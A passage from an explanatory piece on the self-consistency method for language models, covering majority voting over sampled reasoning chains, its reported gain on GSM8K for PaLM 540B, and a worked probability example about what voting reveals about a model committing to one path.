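Alternatives do change the final answer in a method called self-consistency, but a program outside the model combines them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023) sampled many written chains of reasoning for each question, ignored the reasoning and chose the most common final answer. With 40 chains per question, this raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

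The vote approximates marginalising over written chains. In the earlier example of 1,000 chains that each name one country, "peso" wins by about 600 votes to 400, although A is the most common country. Without the roughly 350 chains that name B, "franc" wins by about 400 to 250. Self-consistency therefore passes the runner-up test by construction, even if every chain commits to one country.

Small samples will often miss the most likely answer. With the same probabilities, a single chain gives "peso" 60% of the time, a majority vote over five chains 68% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 chains about 98% of the time. A model that marginalised internally could give "peso" the highest probability in a single run.

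The 56.5% baseline came from one chain per question, in which the model always chose the most likely next token. The gain from voting shows that this chain often reached a different answer from most of the sampled chains. In those cases, the other chains contained useful information that the single chain didn't use. This fits the idea that a model commits to a path as it writes, but we can't tell from voting whether the hidden states still contained the alternatives.
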